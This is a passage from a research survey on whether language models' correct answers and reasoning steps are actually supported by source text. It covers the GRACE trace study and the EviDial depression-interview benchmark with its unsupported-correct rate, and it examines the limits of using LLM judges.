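A stated reason can also fail because the evidence it cites is not in the text. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, distinguish this problem from that of hidden reasons. A step in a reasoning trace may accurately describe how the model got its answer but contradict the document it was given, or it may fit the document but misdescribe the model's process. The researchers had people check each step of 437 traces against the source text. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5 per cent reached the correct answer. They chose traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so this figure does not describe typical traces, but it shows that a correct answer does not guarantee that the steps before it are supported.

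Sometimes no reasoning could help, because nothing in the text settles the label. EviDial, the collection of depression interviews described in the section on defining reliability, measures how often this happens. Xu and colleagues took interviews with 343 people and asked whether the dialogue contains enough evidence to determine if the person has each of eight symptoms, for a total of 2,744 cases.

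A remark counts as evidence only if it is about the person being interviewed and concerns the right period. This excludes "my mother can't sleep at all" and a remark about having insomnia in college. The remark must also cover the relevant parts of the symptom, and the person must not take it back later. Judged this way, the evidence for a symptom can be absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient.

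By this standard, 82.8 per cent of the cases lacked sufficient evidence, but the two sources differed greatly. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1 per cent of the cases from a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but in only 1.9 per cent of those from a set of English interviews, which supplied 79 per cent of all cases. The labels come from clinical scales that may draw on information outside the conversation, so they can be correct even when nobody could derive them from the transcript.

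To score a model, Xu and colleagues define the *unsupported-correct rate*:

unsupported-correct rate = (*U* + *D*) / (*N* − *R*)

*U* is the number of predictions that match the label even though the evidence is absent, partial or conflicting. *D* is the number that match the label even though the dialogue contains sufficient evidence for the opposite answer. *N* is the planned number of predictions, and *R* is the number for which nobody could determine the state of the evidence. *R* was zero in the test of three models.

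The unsupported-correct rate is a share of all cases, including unanswered ones, so it differs from the share of *correct* predictions that lack support. Given a plain instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 82 of 87 cases and got 52 right, 43 of them without support. Its unsupported-correct rate was therefore 43/87, or 49 per cent, while 43/52, or 83 per cent, of its correct predictions lacked support. Across all models and prompts, the unsupported-correct rate ranged from 20.7 to 54.0 per cent, and the share of correct predictions that lacked support ranged from 69.2 to 96.9 per cent.

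The first measure can improve because the model is right less often. This happened when the same model was prompted to give the evidence and the answer in a structured form. Its unsupported-correct rate fell to 36 per cent, but it made only 32 correct predictions, and 31 of them lacked support.

Asking for evidence did not solve the problem, and it is of limited use if a model cannot tell when evidence is missing. One prompt required the model to quote a decisive remark from the patient and check that it concerned the right person and period. The unsupported-correct rate stayed between 47 and 54 per cent. Another prompt let the model decline whenever the interview did not contain enough information. The models answered only 35 to 68 per cent of the cases, but at least 69 per cent of their correct answers were unsupported.

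Each of the three models got 52 cases right with the plain instruction, and 42 of these cases were the same for all three. The dialogue properly supported the label in only eight of the 42. In six, it supported the opposite answer, so a model that based its answer on the dialogue would have been marked wrong.

The figures are open to doubt because language models judged the evidence, with fewer than two judgements per case on average. Agreement between such judges is not very reassuring, because they tend to make the same mistakes. An earlier panel of five agreed on most cases but provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. When the researchers altered dialogues in ways that should have changed the verdict, no model judge responded correctly more than a third of the time on any type of change, while people did so 80 to 92 per cent of the time.

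A check with human annotators was more encouraging. Two people labelled 120 cases independently, a third settled their disagreements, and the automatic verdicts matched the human ones in 76.5 per cent of cases. Rescoring the models with the human verdicts lowered the average share of unsupported correct predictions only from 81.8 to 79.1 per cent. However, the models were small and each was tested on the 87 cases once per prompt, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

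The high share of unsupported correct predictions reflects the interviews more than the models. If 82.8 per cent of all cases lack sufficient evidence, roughly the same share of a guessing model's correct answers would lack it too. The results for the real models fall on both sides of this figure. They show that accuracy on such a collection cannot demonstrate skill at assessing patients from what they say.

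A model's stated reason does not establish how it chose its label. A model that predicts "no sleep problem" without evidence may be relying on how common the symptom is in the collection, on the person's general tone, or on something else. To find out, someone would have to change the parts of the interview it might be relying on and see whether the prediction changed.
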